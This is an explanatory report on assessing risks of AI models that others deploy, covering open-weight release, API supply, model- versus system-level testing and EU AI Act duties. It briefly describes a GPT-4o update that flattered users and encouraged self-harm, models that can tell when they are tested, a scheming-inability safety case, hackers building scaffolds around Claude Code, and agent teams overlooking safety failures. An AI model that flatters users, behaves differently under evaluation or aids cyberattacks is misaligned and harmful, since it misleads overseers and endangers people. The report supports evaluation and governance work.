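# Evaluating the risks of general-purpose AI models that others deploy: open-weight releases and supply to businesses

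## Models, systems and release routes

A general-purpose AI model is a trained model that can do many different tasks and that companies can build into many different products. It is a file of numbers, called weights, which are set during training and determine how the model turns an input, such as a question, into an output. Before the model can do anything, someone has to load it onto hardware, write the instructions it works under, connect it to tools and data, give it an interface and decide which filters and human checks to put around it. The model and these additions together make up an AI system. NTIA, the US telecommunications agency, made the same distinction in its 2024 report on publicly available weights, where it treated a model as "a component of an information system".

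The same model can reach people by very different routes. Suppose a company, the developer, trains a model and uses all of them. It puts the model into its own chat app. It sells access through an API (application programming interface), so that a bank's software can send text to the developer's servers and get an answer back. A cloud company resells the model from its data centres to customers who already rent computing there. A hospital group that wants to keep patient records on site signs a contract for a private copy of the weights and runs it on its own servers. The developer also posts the weights on a public website, where anyone can download them. The API, the cloud platform and the private copy are all forms of business supply, and the public download makes the model open-weight.

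Most of these routes involve other parties. If the bank builds its own customer-service assistant on the API, it is a system builder (a "downstream provider" in EU law, where the developer is the model's "provider"). It is also the deployer, meaning the organisation or person that uses a system under its own authority. If the bank instead buys a finished assistant from a software firm, the firm is the system builder and the bank is only the deployer. Someone who downloads the weights and trains them further, for example on legal documents, is a modifier. When the developer offers its own chat app, it is also the system builder and runs the whole service, which makes the app's risks easier to evaluate.

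Few companies use all five routes. Anthropic does not publish its models' weights, and according to the investment-research site Sacra, software developers reach its Claude models through its own API or through Amazon Bedrock, Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry. According to *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025), the Chinese developer DeepSeek published the weights of its V3 model and offered the model through its own interface and API, and third parties also offered it through interfaces and APIs.

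### What the developer still controls

What a developer can do after release depends mostly on who runs the servers.

| Route | See use? | Filter inputs and outputs? | Update the model? | Cut off a user? | Withdraw the model? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own product | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| API for businesses | The traffic, but not the product around it | Yes | Yes | The business customer, yes; its end users only if the customer identifies them | Yes |
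| Resale through a cloud platform | Depends on what the cloud company passes on | Depends on the agreement with the cloud company | Through the cloud company | Through the cloud company | Through the cloud company |
| Private copy on a customer's servers | Only what the customer reports | No; the customer runs any filters | Only if the customer installs the new version | By contract, not by a switch | By contract; the customer must delete the file |
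| Public download | No | No; users can remove them | Can publish a new version, cannot replace old copies | No | No; can only stop offering the file |

The API row is well supported. Solaiman and colleagues note that the operator of an API can monitor it, limit the rate of requests, and authenticate or block users at any time. But monitoring raises privacy concerns and is expensive when traffic is heavy, and a filter that blocks harmless requests drives customers away. The cloud and private-copy rows are less certain because contracts differ. Their entries describe what follows from the location of the servers, not the terms of any particular contract.

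A private copy gives the customer advantages that are also losses for the developer. Solaiman and colleagues list them for local hosting in general: privacy for sensitive data, a version that never changes without warning, no dependence on an outside supplier, and freedom to retrain. The developer still knows who holds a private copy and has a contract with them, neither of which is true of a public download.

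### Why a download is final

Two OpenAI releases show the difference between hosting a model and publishing its weights. In April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, which it hosted. Outside evaluators then found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to the previous version. Later that year it published the weights of gpt-oss-120b, which soon had more than 3 million downloads a month. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) compares the two cases and notes that OpenAI could not have withdrawn gpt-oss if someone had found a comparable fault in it.

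Each download of an open-weight model is a complete working copy. Its holder can alter it, pass it on and run it without contacting the developer. If the original website removes the file, other people can keep sharing it. NTIA gives the example of Mixtral 8x7B, which the French company Mistral AI released over BitTorrent, a file-sharing protocol with no central server to shut down. A developer can publish a content filter along with the weights, but anyone running the model can leave the filter out.

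Some partial remedies remain. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* notes that halting downloads slows a model's spread, though it cannot reverse it, and that a safer replacement can make the faulty version obsolete sooner. Hardware requirements also slow the spread. Solaiman and colleagues estimated in early 2025 that running Meta's Llama 3.1 405B locally took at least eight high-end Nvidia processors, which cost about $200,000 excluding servers. Users of models that large tend to rent space in commercial data centres, so NTIA expects how well legal tools such as takedown requests work to depend on a model's size and use.

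Data-centre operators can't intervene when a small model runs on a user's own hardware. Cut-down versions of DeepSeek's reasoning model, for example, run on a personal computer. Small models also make up most downloads. The Chinese outlet 腾讯科技, in *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”* (2026), cites figures from Hugging Face, the main public website for sharing models. Models with fewer than a billion parameters (the individual numbers in the weights) account for 83% of all downloads to date from the site, and those with more than 100 billion account for 1%. The models with the most dangerous capabilities are likely to be large, so a data-centre operator may still be able to intervene, but that may not last because compression techniques keep lowering the hardware a given model needs.

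### Open weights, open source and the range between

Most downloadable models are not open-source by the standard definition, though people often call them that. The Open Source Initiative (OSI), which maintains the definition, asks for information about the training data as well as the weights. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) covers sixteen notable open releases, and none of them came with the data recipe that the OSI asks for. Mozilla also describes a fully open release, in which a Swiss public consortium published the weights, data and training code of a national model. The lack of data information matters a good deal for risk evaluation, because an outsider with only the weights can run, probe and retrain a model but has to guess at what it learned from. Some licences also forbid certain uses of weights that anyone can download, but such terms are hard to enforce.

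Closed and open are the ends of a range. A developer can keep a model in-house, give it to a few testers, host it for the public, let customers fine-tune it (train it further) through an API without handing over the weights, give the weights to vetted researchers, or publish them to everyone. It can also move along this range in stages. Casper and colleagues examine three other intermediate options, all of them technical. Split deployment keeps part of the model on the developer's server and puts the rest on the user's device. This slows the model down, because the two machines must exchange messages at every step of generating text, and attackers may be able to reconstruct the part on the server. Hardware locking ties a model to particular secure chips, which many users will not have. Homomorphic encryption would let a developer publish a model in encrypted form and remain the only one able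 to encrypt inputs for it, but existing tools handle only tens of millions of parameters, while the largest Chinese open models of early 2026 had between 754 billion and 2.78 trillion. None of the three counts as open-weight release, since the user can never run the whole model independently, and none looks practical soon for frontier models.

Solaiman and colleagues argue that even this range covers only release, which determines which parts of a system are available. It leaves out access, which is whether people can actually use those parts. Access depends on computing resources, technical skill, convenience, and how well the model suits the task, for instance whether it works in the user's language. A closed model with an easy chat window may therefore help more unskilled wrongdoers than an open one that needs a rack of processors. This is a sound reason not to assume that "open" means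 "widely used". The point about recall still holds, because the developer cannot withdraw a published model if access to it later becomes cheaper.

### How much use goes by each route

Use is usually measured in tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads or writes and that suppliers bill for. OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026* (2026) draws on data from the company's gateway, through which software developers can call models from dozens of labs. Open-weight models accounted for 78% of the gateway's tokens in the week of 23 November 2026, up from 31% a year earlier. Kitson (2026), in *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time*, reports a share of 56% in August on a similar gateway run by the web-hosting company Vercel.

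Larger organisations use open-weight models less, though the gap is closing. The data company Databricks publishes an index based on anonymised data from more than 10,000 organisations (Le Monde Informatique, *IA en entreprise*, 2026). In that index, the open-weight share of tokens rose from 7.3% in July to 30.9% in November (Blake, *Open-Weight AI Model Use Quadrupled in Enterprises*, 2026). Menlo Ventures' *2026: The State of Enterprise AI* (2026) gives a lower estimate of 19% of enterprise usage. Menlo, an investor in Anthropic, relied mainly on a September survey of 400 US decision-makers. The estimates differ mostly because they count different customers, but all of them show open-weight use rising.

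Spending is split very differently from usage. Closed models receive nearly three-quarters of the money spent on OpenRouter. Menlo estimates that open models account for 4% of enterprise spending, and that Anthropic receives 55% of what enterprises pay for APIs, OpenAI 31% and Google 9%. Anthropic's revenue for the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue*). Businesses supply roughly 80% of the company's revenue, according to Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money*, and in April more than 1,000 of them were spending at a rate above $1 million a year.

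When a company calls an open-weight model through the OpenRouter gateway, the model usually runs on a hosting firm's servers. OpenRouter now lists 131 such providers, and several may compete to serve the same model. The developer cannot see this use, but the host could monitor it, filter it or refuse a customer. Use is hidden from all outsiders only when people run the weights on their own machines, and gateway figures do not include that traffic.

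Modified versions are just as hard to count. Hugging Face holds more than 3 million public models, including over 170,000 that people have built from the Qwen models of the Chinese company Alibaba, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *Hugging Face报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI，性能落后闭源模型2至5个月* (2026). According to figures in 腾讯科技's article, 85.6% of models on the site had fewer than 200 downloads over their lifetime, while 1.5% accounted for 99.2% of all downloads. An evaluator could therefore cover most ordinary use by testing a small fraction of the models, but a model that someone has altered for a harmful purpose can do damage with very few downloads.

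### Testing a model and testing a system

Model-level evaluation tests a model's capabilities and tendencies apart from any product. It can establish what the model knows, what tasks it can complete under stated conditions and how readily it refuses harmful requests. System-level evaluation tests a system with its real tools, safeguards, users and setting. It can establish whether the filters catch what they should, whether reviewers notice errors in the outputs, and what happens when the model can act on a live database. Its results hold for the system as configured on the day of the test, and if the system builder uses a model through an API, the supplier may change that model afterwards.

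Even a model-level test needs some software around the model, so the boundary between testing a model and testing a system is blurry in practice. The DeepSWE software-engineering test handles this by running every model in the same scaffold, the software that lets a model plan, use tools and work through many steps. According to 凤凰网, the open models GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 each solved 69% of its tasks. Those scores would have been harder to compare if each model had used a different scaffold. Other rankings mix the two levels. Mozilla cautions that a prominent index scored the closed models Fable 5 and Sol as deployed systems with fallbacks, so their scores partly reflect the product.

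Model-level and system-level test results cannot substitute for each other. In one experiment that Casper and colleagues describe, researchers filtered material related to biological threats out of a model's training data. The resulting model knew little about the subject, but it could still answer questions about it when the researchers supplied a textbook or paper containing the answer. A model-level test would correctly have found that the model lacked this knowledge, but connecting the model to a search engine would have produced a system with access to it. Likewise, testing a product with good filters reveals little about the model once someone else hosts it without them.

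Laws and companies' own safety frameworks place much of the duty to evaluate on the developer, but some of the evidence comes from systems that others run. For example, *美国企业开源模型账单，89%付给中国AI* (观察者网, 2026) describes how the American coding company Cursor built on a Chinese open model and trained it further using infrastructure from Fireworks, another American firm. The model's developer can test the model it published, but it did not choose Cursor's training data or tools, does not see what Cursor's customers ask for, and may learn from the news if the product causes harm. Such arrangements are still fairly rare. In Menlo's survey, 10% of AI developers did this kind of further training, up from 6% in 2025, and 91% of those relied on outside partners.

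A developer that supplies an API is better placed, though by less than the table might suggest. It sees the requests, subject to any confidentiality it has promised its customers, and the model's answers. When a bank uses the API, only the bank knows whether a clerk checked an answer before acting on it or software sent it straight to a customer. But the bank has neither the weights nor the training data, and cannot run the developer's tests.

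## Why the same model carries different risks in different systems

A risk estimate for the bank's assistant needs facts from both companies. Under ISO/IEC Guide 51, an international standard, something is safe if it carries no intolerable risk, and risk depends on how likely and how severe the harm is. *The Conscience Fallacy* (2026) starts from this definition and adds the safety engineer Nancy Leveson's principle that safety emerges from a whole system rather than any single component. Engineers therefore begin assessing a self-driving car by looking at its operating conditions, such as road layout, speed limits and weather. McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, contrast this "downstream" work with the "upstream" tests common for frontier models. Upstream tests check a model's behavior regardless of its application, for example whether it will explain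 how to make a bomb.

Upstream tests can show how bad a model's behaviour gets and how easily a user can cause it, even when nobody knows which product will use the model. Pinacho-Davidson (2026), in *Operational Assurance for LLM-Based Systems under Governance Opacity*, calls this severity and reserves "risk" for what happens when the behaviour occurs in a setting with particular users, institutions and information. An evaluator needs at least eight inputs to get from severity to risk.

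| Input | What the evaluator needs to know | Who usually holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | The task, and what follows if the system gets it wrong | System builder; the deployer, if it uses the system for something else |
| Users | How many there are, their skills, vulnerabilities and motives | Deployer |
| Tools and permissions | What the model can read, change, buy or run | System builder chooses the tools; deployer grants the permissions |
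| Instructions | The standing prompt and any documents sent with each request | System builder; an API supplier can see them in the traffic |
| Filters | What they block, and how often they miss | Whoever runs them: developer, host or system builder |
| Human review | Who checks outputs, how carefully, and whether they can stop an action | Deployer |
| Scale | Number of sessions and of copies running at once | Deployer for its own system; API supplier for its total traffic; nobody for downloads |
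| Surroundings | Other software, other AI agents, and outside defences such as fraud checks | Split between the deployer, other companies and public bodies |

Even a company that fills every role may not write these inputs down. Google DeepMind published a safety case (a structured argument backed by evidence) that one of its models was unable to scheme against its overseers. According to *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), the document left unclear whether "AI model" meant the language model alone or also its scaffolds, long-term memory, tools and guardrails. It covered internal deployment but did not fully describe which teams would use the model, for what, and under whose oversight. DeepMind could presumably have supplied all of this information, while the developer of a downloaded model usually could not.

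### A worked example

The figures here are invented. Suppose the harm in question is a successful cyberattack on a third party, and an evaluator wants to know how many to expect in a year from three systems built on the same model:

expected harmful successes = sessions × share of harmful attempts × success rate × share not blocked

| System (invented figures) | Sessions | Share of harmful attempts | Success rate | Share not blocked | Expected harmful successes |
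|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank's support bot | 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.0002 |
| Coding agent | 1,000,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Unfiltered downloads | 100,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.4 | 1 | 40 |

The success rate is the share of attempts that would work if nothing blocked them. It is low for the support bot because the bot can look up a balance but cannot run code.

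Suppose the developer tests the model with good tools and reports a success rate of 0.4. That rate is correct for both the coding agent and the downloads, but the downloads produce a hundred times as many expected attacks. They have a tenth of the sessions, but the share of harmful attempts is a hundred times higher and nothing blocks those attempts. For the support bot, the reported rate is twenty times too high. Differences in who uses the bot and how well the filters work separate it from the coding agent by another factor of a hundred. A single model-level score gives only one of the four factors, and only for systems that resemble the test.

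The score still matters, because halving the success rate halves the expected harm in every row. But the arithmetic counts attacks without weighting them by severity, so forty petty frauds would look worse than a substantial chance of one disaster. It also covers only deliberate misuse, not accidents. The factors affect one another too, because someone refused by the coding agent can download the weights and try again. The share of harmful attempts among downloads is the least certain figure, since nobody observes it. If that share were the same as for the coding agent, the expected number would fall from 40 to 0.4.

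The measured success rate may not carry over to real use. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) mentions error-prone models that scored about as well on benchmarks as more reliable ones, which suggests that some harms appear only in deployment. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (2026) formalises this problem. If a model's behaviour depends on an input feature that is rare in tests but common in use, querying the model in tests reveals little about the risk in use. The paper mainly concerns models that can tell when someone is testing them, but the feature could also be something ordinary, such as a bank's internal jargon.

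### Whether safety can be a property of a model

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the strongest general claim of this kind in *AI safety is not a model property* (2024). They argue that, with a few exceptions, a safety question about a model has no meaning until someone specifies the context of use. Their main example is phishing. A phishing email may tell an employee about an urgent deadline and ask them to open an attachment, as many honest emails do. The malicious part is in the attachment, which the model has no access to, so the model could refuse to write phishing emails only by refusing to write emails at all.

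They apply the same reasoning to biology and propaganda. Most questions a would-be bioterrorist needs to ask are about synthetic biology in general, so a model that could never help one would have to refuse all bioengineering requests. A propagandist can request accurate news summaries and add the misleading context elsewhere. In research they cite, true but misleading content increased vaccine hesitancy 50 times as much as false content did. None of these cases requires a jailbreak, meaning a prompt that defeats the model's safety training. The attacker chooses what information to give the model, so even perfectly trained refusals would be based on incomplete information, and would allow some misuse while blocking many innocent requests.

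Narayanan and Kapoor limit the claim to misuse and think it holds less strongly for accidents and bias. They also make exceptions for material that is harmful however it is used, such as child sexual abuse imagery, and for memorised copyrighted text. They first included intimate images made without consent as another exception, but withdrew it when a reader pointed out that a model cannot determine whether the person consented. Developers can still block all nudity, and many do, because this hinders legitimate users far less than blocking all email would.

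Two months later, Cullen O'Keefe replied in *AI safety is sometimes a model property* (2024) that some safety measures belong at the model level and others at the level of the system or its setting, and that blanket statements in either direction are unhelpful. The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest, since Narayanan and Kapoor say explicitly that testing and aligning models is not useless. They are right that a success rate alone is not a risk estimate, but their biology example sets too high a standard. A developer does not need to be sure that a model can never help a bioterrorist, because even partly reducing the success rate reduces expected harm in every system built on the model. Once the weights are public, the success rate is almost the only factor the developer can have influenced, though people who modify the model may undo the reduction.

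Some of the essay's evidence is now dated. In 2024 it concluded that open models added little risk in automated vulnerability detection. Two years later, a version of Anthropic's Mythos Preview became the first model to complete both of the simulated network attacks that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) uses as tests, according to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026). Mythos Preview is not an open model, but the 2024 conclusion may no longer hold for newer models, open or closed.

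The essay's point about incentives has held up better. Developers have good reason to check whether their model produces dangerous text, because they can train it to stop. They have less reason to build the best possible hacking system around their own model, because they may discover a danger they can't fix and would then have to release the model knowingly or hold it back. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore want outside parties to lead such tests and the results to serve as early warning for defenders.

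### Three layers of evaluation

Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues at Google DeepMind had already proposed a way to add the missing context in steps. Their 2023 paper, *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems*, divides evaluation into three layers. Capability evaluation examines the technology itself, including its outputs, training data and filters. Human-interaction evaluation studies whether the technology works for the people who use it, whether it works worse for some groups, and whether users come to rely on it too much. Systemic-impact evaluation looks at institutions, the economy and the environment, where effects too small to notice in one conversation can add up.

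They use misinformation as an example of how the layers differ. A capability test can measure how often a model states falsehoods. Finding out whether anyone believes them requires a study with people, because belief depends on who is reading and on whether the product labels its output as synthetic. Whether trust in the news suffers depends on social norms and on institutions such as fact-checkers.

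For the bank's assistant, a capability test could measure the model's errors about overdraft rules. A study of customers could show whether they act on wrong answers, and a financial regulator could examine what happens if twenty banks use the same model and all make the same mistake. Weidinger and colleagues divide the work in roughly this way. They give developers the main responsibility for testing capability, consider application developers best placed to study interaction, and often look to governments and other third parties to assess systemic effects. The layers need not be evaluated in sequence. For example, economists can study a comparable technology before a new model is released.

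Their first layer is broader than model-level evaluation, because they use "AI system" for a model that may already include filters and is ready to go into a product. Testing that system still leaves out the product's tools, users and setting. In a survey of the safety evaluations available in October 2023, they found that most assessed only capability and three-quarters covered only text.

Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025), in *Safe for Whom?*, show how much the user alone can change how safe an answer is. They asked GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro common health and finance questions. Health and finance professionals wrote profiles of people with low, medium and high vulnerability, based on factors such as debt, isolation and chronic illness. Another model then rated the same answers for safety on a seven-point scale, with and without a user profile. The answers scored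 about 5 ("safe") without a profile and about 3 ("somewhat unsafe") for highly vulnerable users. For the least vulnerable users, the score stayed the same or rose slightly.

Adding up to five personal facts to the question at best narrowed the gap, whether the researchers chose facts that users said they would disclose or facts that professionals thought most relevant. The exact scores may be unreliable because nobody checked the judge against human ratings, but the drop for highly vulnerable users appeared with all three models and in both fields. A developer that tests answers for an average user will miss this drop, so a debt-advice charity building on the model would need to test it with its own clients in mind.

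### Capability that comes from outside the model

A developer measures the success rate at one moment, with its own tools and budget. In *Position: Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains*, Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026) argue that performance can rise afterwards even if nobody trains a better base model. They sort these "non-model gains" by source.

*Inference gain* comes from using more computing power while the model works on a task, so that it can reason for longer or make many attempts. Goemans and colleagues cite Qwen3-4B, a small open model that matched OpenAI's larger o3-mini on high effort by using a technique for combining its own attempts. DeepSeek-V3.2 likewise beat the generally stronger Gemini 3 on several benchmarks by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens.

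*Systems gain* comes from what a builder adds to a model: tools, scaffolds, teams of agents, or further training for a narrow job. Google's Big Sleep joined a language model to a code browser and a debugger, and became the first such agent to discover a zero-day, a software flaw unknown to those who could fix it. In 2025 a Chinese state-sponsored group built a complex hacking scaffold around Anthropic's Claude Code. Goemans and colleagues acknowledge that most products add nothing of this kind. But such a scaffold can spread freely once its design is public, and building one costs little compared with training a model.

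*Asset gain* comes from combining a model with something its developer does not have, such as classified data, undisclosed software flaws or specialised hardware. The gain is hard to estimate because the developer lacks the asset. Goemans and colleagues cite research in which specialised datasets improved performance as much as a thousandfold increase in training compute would have. The filtered model that could answer questions about biological threats once researchers gave it a textbook is a mild case, since anyone can get a textbook, whereas only a few organisations hold the assets that Goemans and colleagues have in mind. Goemans and colleagues expect three further sources to matter more in future: robot bodies, models that keep learning after release, and the combined effects of very wide use.

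They consider the objection that the base model still limits what any system around it can do. Big Sleep and most other striking demonstrations used models at or near the frontier. If this is generally true, a developer that tests its base model thoroughly has already covered most of the important risks.

The best evidence on inference gain comes from McFadyen and colleagues, most of them at AISI, who drew on tests of 12 models across seven benchmarks. The tests allowed token budgets ten to a thousand times the usual size and repeated answer submissions. Scores kept rising well past the normal cut-off on cybersecurity, research-level mathematics and work in a computer terminal, and rose less on some other benchmarks. Newer models generally reached higher scores at large budgets and solved harder tasks there. How much a system gains from extra computing therefore depends on its base model,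 and a test with a small fixed budget can understate the newest models' abilities the most.

Testing with too little computing can greatly understate a model's cyber capabilities. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compared seven models and found no point at which more computing stopped helping. According to the news site The Decoder, AISI estimates that the length of cyber task models can complete doubles every 67 to 91 days with 2.5 million tokens per attempt, and every 40 to 50 days with 50 million. An evaluator who uses the smaller budget will therefore see slower progress than an attacker who can afford the larger one.

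Goemans and colleagues answer the objection by separating the best possible performance from the number of people who can reach a dangerous level. The base model may determine the best performance while cheap computing and shared scaffolds increase the number of people. In the worked example, a published hacking scaffold would raise the success rate in the bottom row and probably draw in more people willing to try. They answer the objection well but concede a lot to it. Their Qwen and DeepSeek examples show models catching up with particular rivals on particular tests, which falls well short of a weak model overtaking the frontier. Thorough testing of the base model is therefore still the most informative step a developer can take, provided the budget and tools resemble what a capable outsider would use. Such testing can't settle asset gain, because the developer does not have the asset.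 Goemans and colleagues therefore want oversight of systems, companies, agents and cloud services to complement model testing.

### Effects that appear only in groups of agents

System builders increasingly run several agents as a team, where each agent is a model that uses tools to work through a task. Alignment tests mostly examine one agent with one user. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams, using five Anthropic models. In each trial, either a single agent or a team of one manager and eight programmers, all running on the same model, built a piece of software. The researchers ran each combination of model and arrangement about 30 times.

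One task was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. The instructions asked it to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. No program could do both, so the agents had to choose a balance. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the teams' programs caught sepsis at a rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agents' programs. The gap was about 35 points with Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6, 5 with Opus 4.1 and 1 with Sonnet 4.6. The other task was to write a news recommender that balanced avoiding misinformation against attracting views. On that task, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the other models had gaps between 12 and 17. A builder could not have predicted a model's gap on one task from its single-agent score or its gap on the other task.

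The researchers attribute much of the sepsis result to diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams ran the finished program less often, noticed fewer failures, and more often left a failure alone because it lay outside their assigned part. These differences statistically accounted for 84% of the gap between teams and single agents on the sepsis task. On the recommender task they accounted for 16%, which was not statistically significant, so the explanation does not generalise well. Group chats and mutual review did not reliably help. The most reliable remedy was to have the manager write a safety specification and put one agent in charge of the whole program's safety. On the sepsis task, this brought teams back to the single-agent level or slightly above.

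These results are also relevant to the objection about base models, though they concern safety behaviour rather than capability. On the sepsis task, the choice of model explained 5% of the variation in safety scores, and the way the agents were organised explained a further 16%. On the recommender task, the model explained 24% and the organisation 6%. All five models came from one company, and the conflict between goals was built into the tasks, so the percentages may not hold elsewhere. Even so, the system builder decides how the agents are organised, and the model's developer may never see that decision.

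*Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) reports an experiment in which groups of nine agents shared a record and requested resources to complete up to eight jobs. In one condition, all nine agents in a group saw the same number in their prompts; in the other, each saw a different number. With the model Sol, agents requested one of the resources almost equally often in both conditions (160 and 158 times out of 216). Yet nine groups with different numbers finished all eight jobs, and no group with a common number did. Testing the agents one at a time could not have revealed this difference, because both conditions used the same set of prompts overall and varied only how they were grouped.

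In other settings, the agents work for different people. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) built 77 scenarios in which several users share something scarce: a computing budget, a clinic's calendar, a group order or booking, or a queue for software changes. Using up to five models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Alibaba, they compared a single coordinator serving everyone with a team in which each user had their own agent. Teams did worse overall in all four settings, even when their agents could exchange messages.

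When users shared a computing budget, teams running Claude Opus 5 achieved 30% of the best possible result, against 64% for the coordinator. As teams grew from four agents to sixteen, the share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66% to 10%. In the clinic scenario, urgent patients needed appointments on a day that was already full. When the facts about a patient arrived over several calls, GPT-5.6 Sol's coordinator succeeded for 93% of patients and its teams for 57%. When all the facts came in one call, the figures were 97% and 93%. Opus 5 teams, however, did better in the clinic without direct messages than with them.

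Some failures had little to do with the model's abilities. In the group orders and bookings, a user's special request nearly always reached the agent that placed the order, but often only after that agent had committed. When the researchers reran failed Opus 5 attempts with a check that blocked the order until the agent had read its messages, 73% honoured the request, compared with 46% when they reran them without the check. In the clinic, stricter booking instructions raised the Opus 5 teams' success rate from 71% to 95%, above the coordinator's 84%.

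Most of these outcomes involve poor service rather than catastrophe, and the scenarios are simulations, but they also show a limit to system-level testing. Each of the clinic's scenarios involved 17 to 52 agents, one for each caller. In a real clinic, those agents might come from several companies, and no system builder would have assembled the group or had a chance to test it.

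## What laws require developers to assess in systems they do not run

The EU's AI Act regulates models and systems separately. A bank that builds a credit-scoring system on a purchased model has duties as a system builder, and the model's developer has others under Articles 53 and 55. The developer's duties begin no later than when it places the model on the EU market, almost regardless of how it releases the model. Recital 97 of the Act mentions release through software libraries, APIs, direct downloads and physical copies, and the European Commission's 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models also mention copying a model onto a customer's own infrastructure. Even a free download counts if the developer offers it in the course of a commercial activity.

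### Who has to assess risk

Article 53 of the EU AI Act requires every developer of a general-purpose model to keep technical documentation for regulators, give system builders the information they need, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the model's training content. The documentation must include test results, but Article 53 does not require developers to assess risk.

Article 55 of the EU AI Act applies only to models "with systemic risk". Developers of these models must evaluate them with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave). They must also assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its hardware against attack. The risks they must assess include those from the model's use, which Article 55 does not limit to use by the developer.

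The definition of systemic risk limits this duty, so developers do not have to assess every product built on their models. Under Article 3(65), the risk must be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, have a significant impact on the EU market, and be able to spread at scale across the value chain, meaning the companies between the developer and the end user. The developer of the model behind the bank's assistant has no systemic risk to assess if the assistant misquotes an overdraft fee, but it does if a coding agent built on the same model lets unskilled people attack power grids.

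The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual sums a computer performs. A common approximation is:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters used per token × tokens of training text

Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from 2024, on about 15.6 trillion tokens. That gives 6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion, or 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, nearly four times the threshold. DeepSeek's V3 has more parameters, 671 billion, but uses only 37 billion of them for each token. Training it on 14.8 trillion tokens took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of the threshold. So a capable open-weight model can fall outside the presumption if its developer trained it efficiently. The Commission can still designate such a model, and the developer of a model above the threshold can argue that it is an exception.

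The threshold may also catch too many models. The experts who chaired the drafting of the EU's safety rules assumed that only 5 to 15 developers would have systemic-risk duties, according to their statement on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page. They cited estimates that hundreds of models would pass 10^25 FLOP within a few years, and suggested that the Commission update the threshold or consider capabilities as well as compute.

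Article 53(2) partly exempts open-source developers. They do not have to prepare the technical documentation or the information for system builders if their licence lets anyone access, use, modify and distribute the model, and if they publish its weights, architecture and usage information. They still need a copyright policy and a summary of the content used for training. Models whose licences forbid certain uses do not qualify.

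The exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk. It is based on the idea that anyone can inspect a published model, so the developer has less need to describe it. But publication doesn't make anyone less likely to use the model for a cyberattack, and it removes most of the developer's means of stopping them. If published models were exempt from Article 55, their developers would not have to assess risk in the cases where they are least able to correct a mistake.

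### One assessment under the Code of Practice

Article 55 does not prescribe a method of assessment. Most of the developers it covers follow a voluntary code, published on 10 July 2025 in three chapters (European Commission, *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*). Samwald, Bengio and colleagues wrote the safety and security chapter, which covers systemic risk (*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*). Signatories agree to numbered commitments and measures.

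Suppose a developer is assessing the risk of cyber offence from a new model that it plans to sell through an API and whose weights it plans to publish six months later. Every signatory has to assess this risk for such a model, along with three others: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of human control; and harmful manipulation.

The developer starts by listing possible sources of the risk, including those in the system around the model. Appendix 1.3.3 lists the model's access to tools, the level of human oversight, the number of business customers and end users, how easily someone could remove the safeguards, the number and motives of likely attackers, interactions with other AI systems, and the release strategy. An evaluator needs nearly the same inputs to get from severity to risk. But the appendix is a checklist, and a developer can consider every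 item on it without estimating a number for any of them.

Next, under Measure 2.2, the developer writes scenarios of how the harm could come about. For the API, an outsider might take over a customer's coding agent. For the published weights, a criminal group might train away the refusals and add its own hacking scaffold. The developer chooses how many scenarios to write and how detailed to make them, as long as they are "appropriate". Few or vague scenarios would give the later steps little system context. Recital (b) gives some direction, since signatories recognise in it that an assessment should cover the system architecture, other software around the model and the computing power available when the model runs.

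Measure 3.2, which covers the tests, requires the developer to examine the model's capabilities, propensities (how it tends to behave), affordances (what its setting lets it do) "and/or" effects. The "and/or" gives the developer considerable freedom, because measuring effects may require a study of real users, while measuring capabilities usually does not. The test conditions should match expected use, for instance by giving the model equivalent tools. The developer then traces how each scenario could lead to harm and estimates the probability and severity. It may express the result as a probability distribution or simply as a label such as "moderate", so it can finish the assessment without estimating the share of users who would attempt an attack.

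A developer can then leave system context out of the release decision itself. For the four compulsory risks, Measure 4.1 requires developers to base tiers on model capabilities and lets them add propensities or risk estimates. A developer could study a dozen deployment scenarios and still base its release decision on whether the model completes a simulated network attack. It would have to justify why that keeps the risk acceptable and leave a safety margin for later gains in capability, tests that understated the model and safeguards that people get around. Capability tiers are practical because a developer can measure capability without anyone's help. However, they would treat the coding agent and the unfiltered downloads in the earlier worked example alike, despite the gap in expected attacks.

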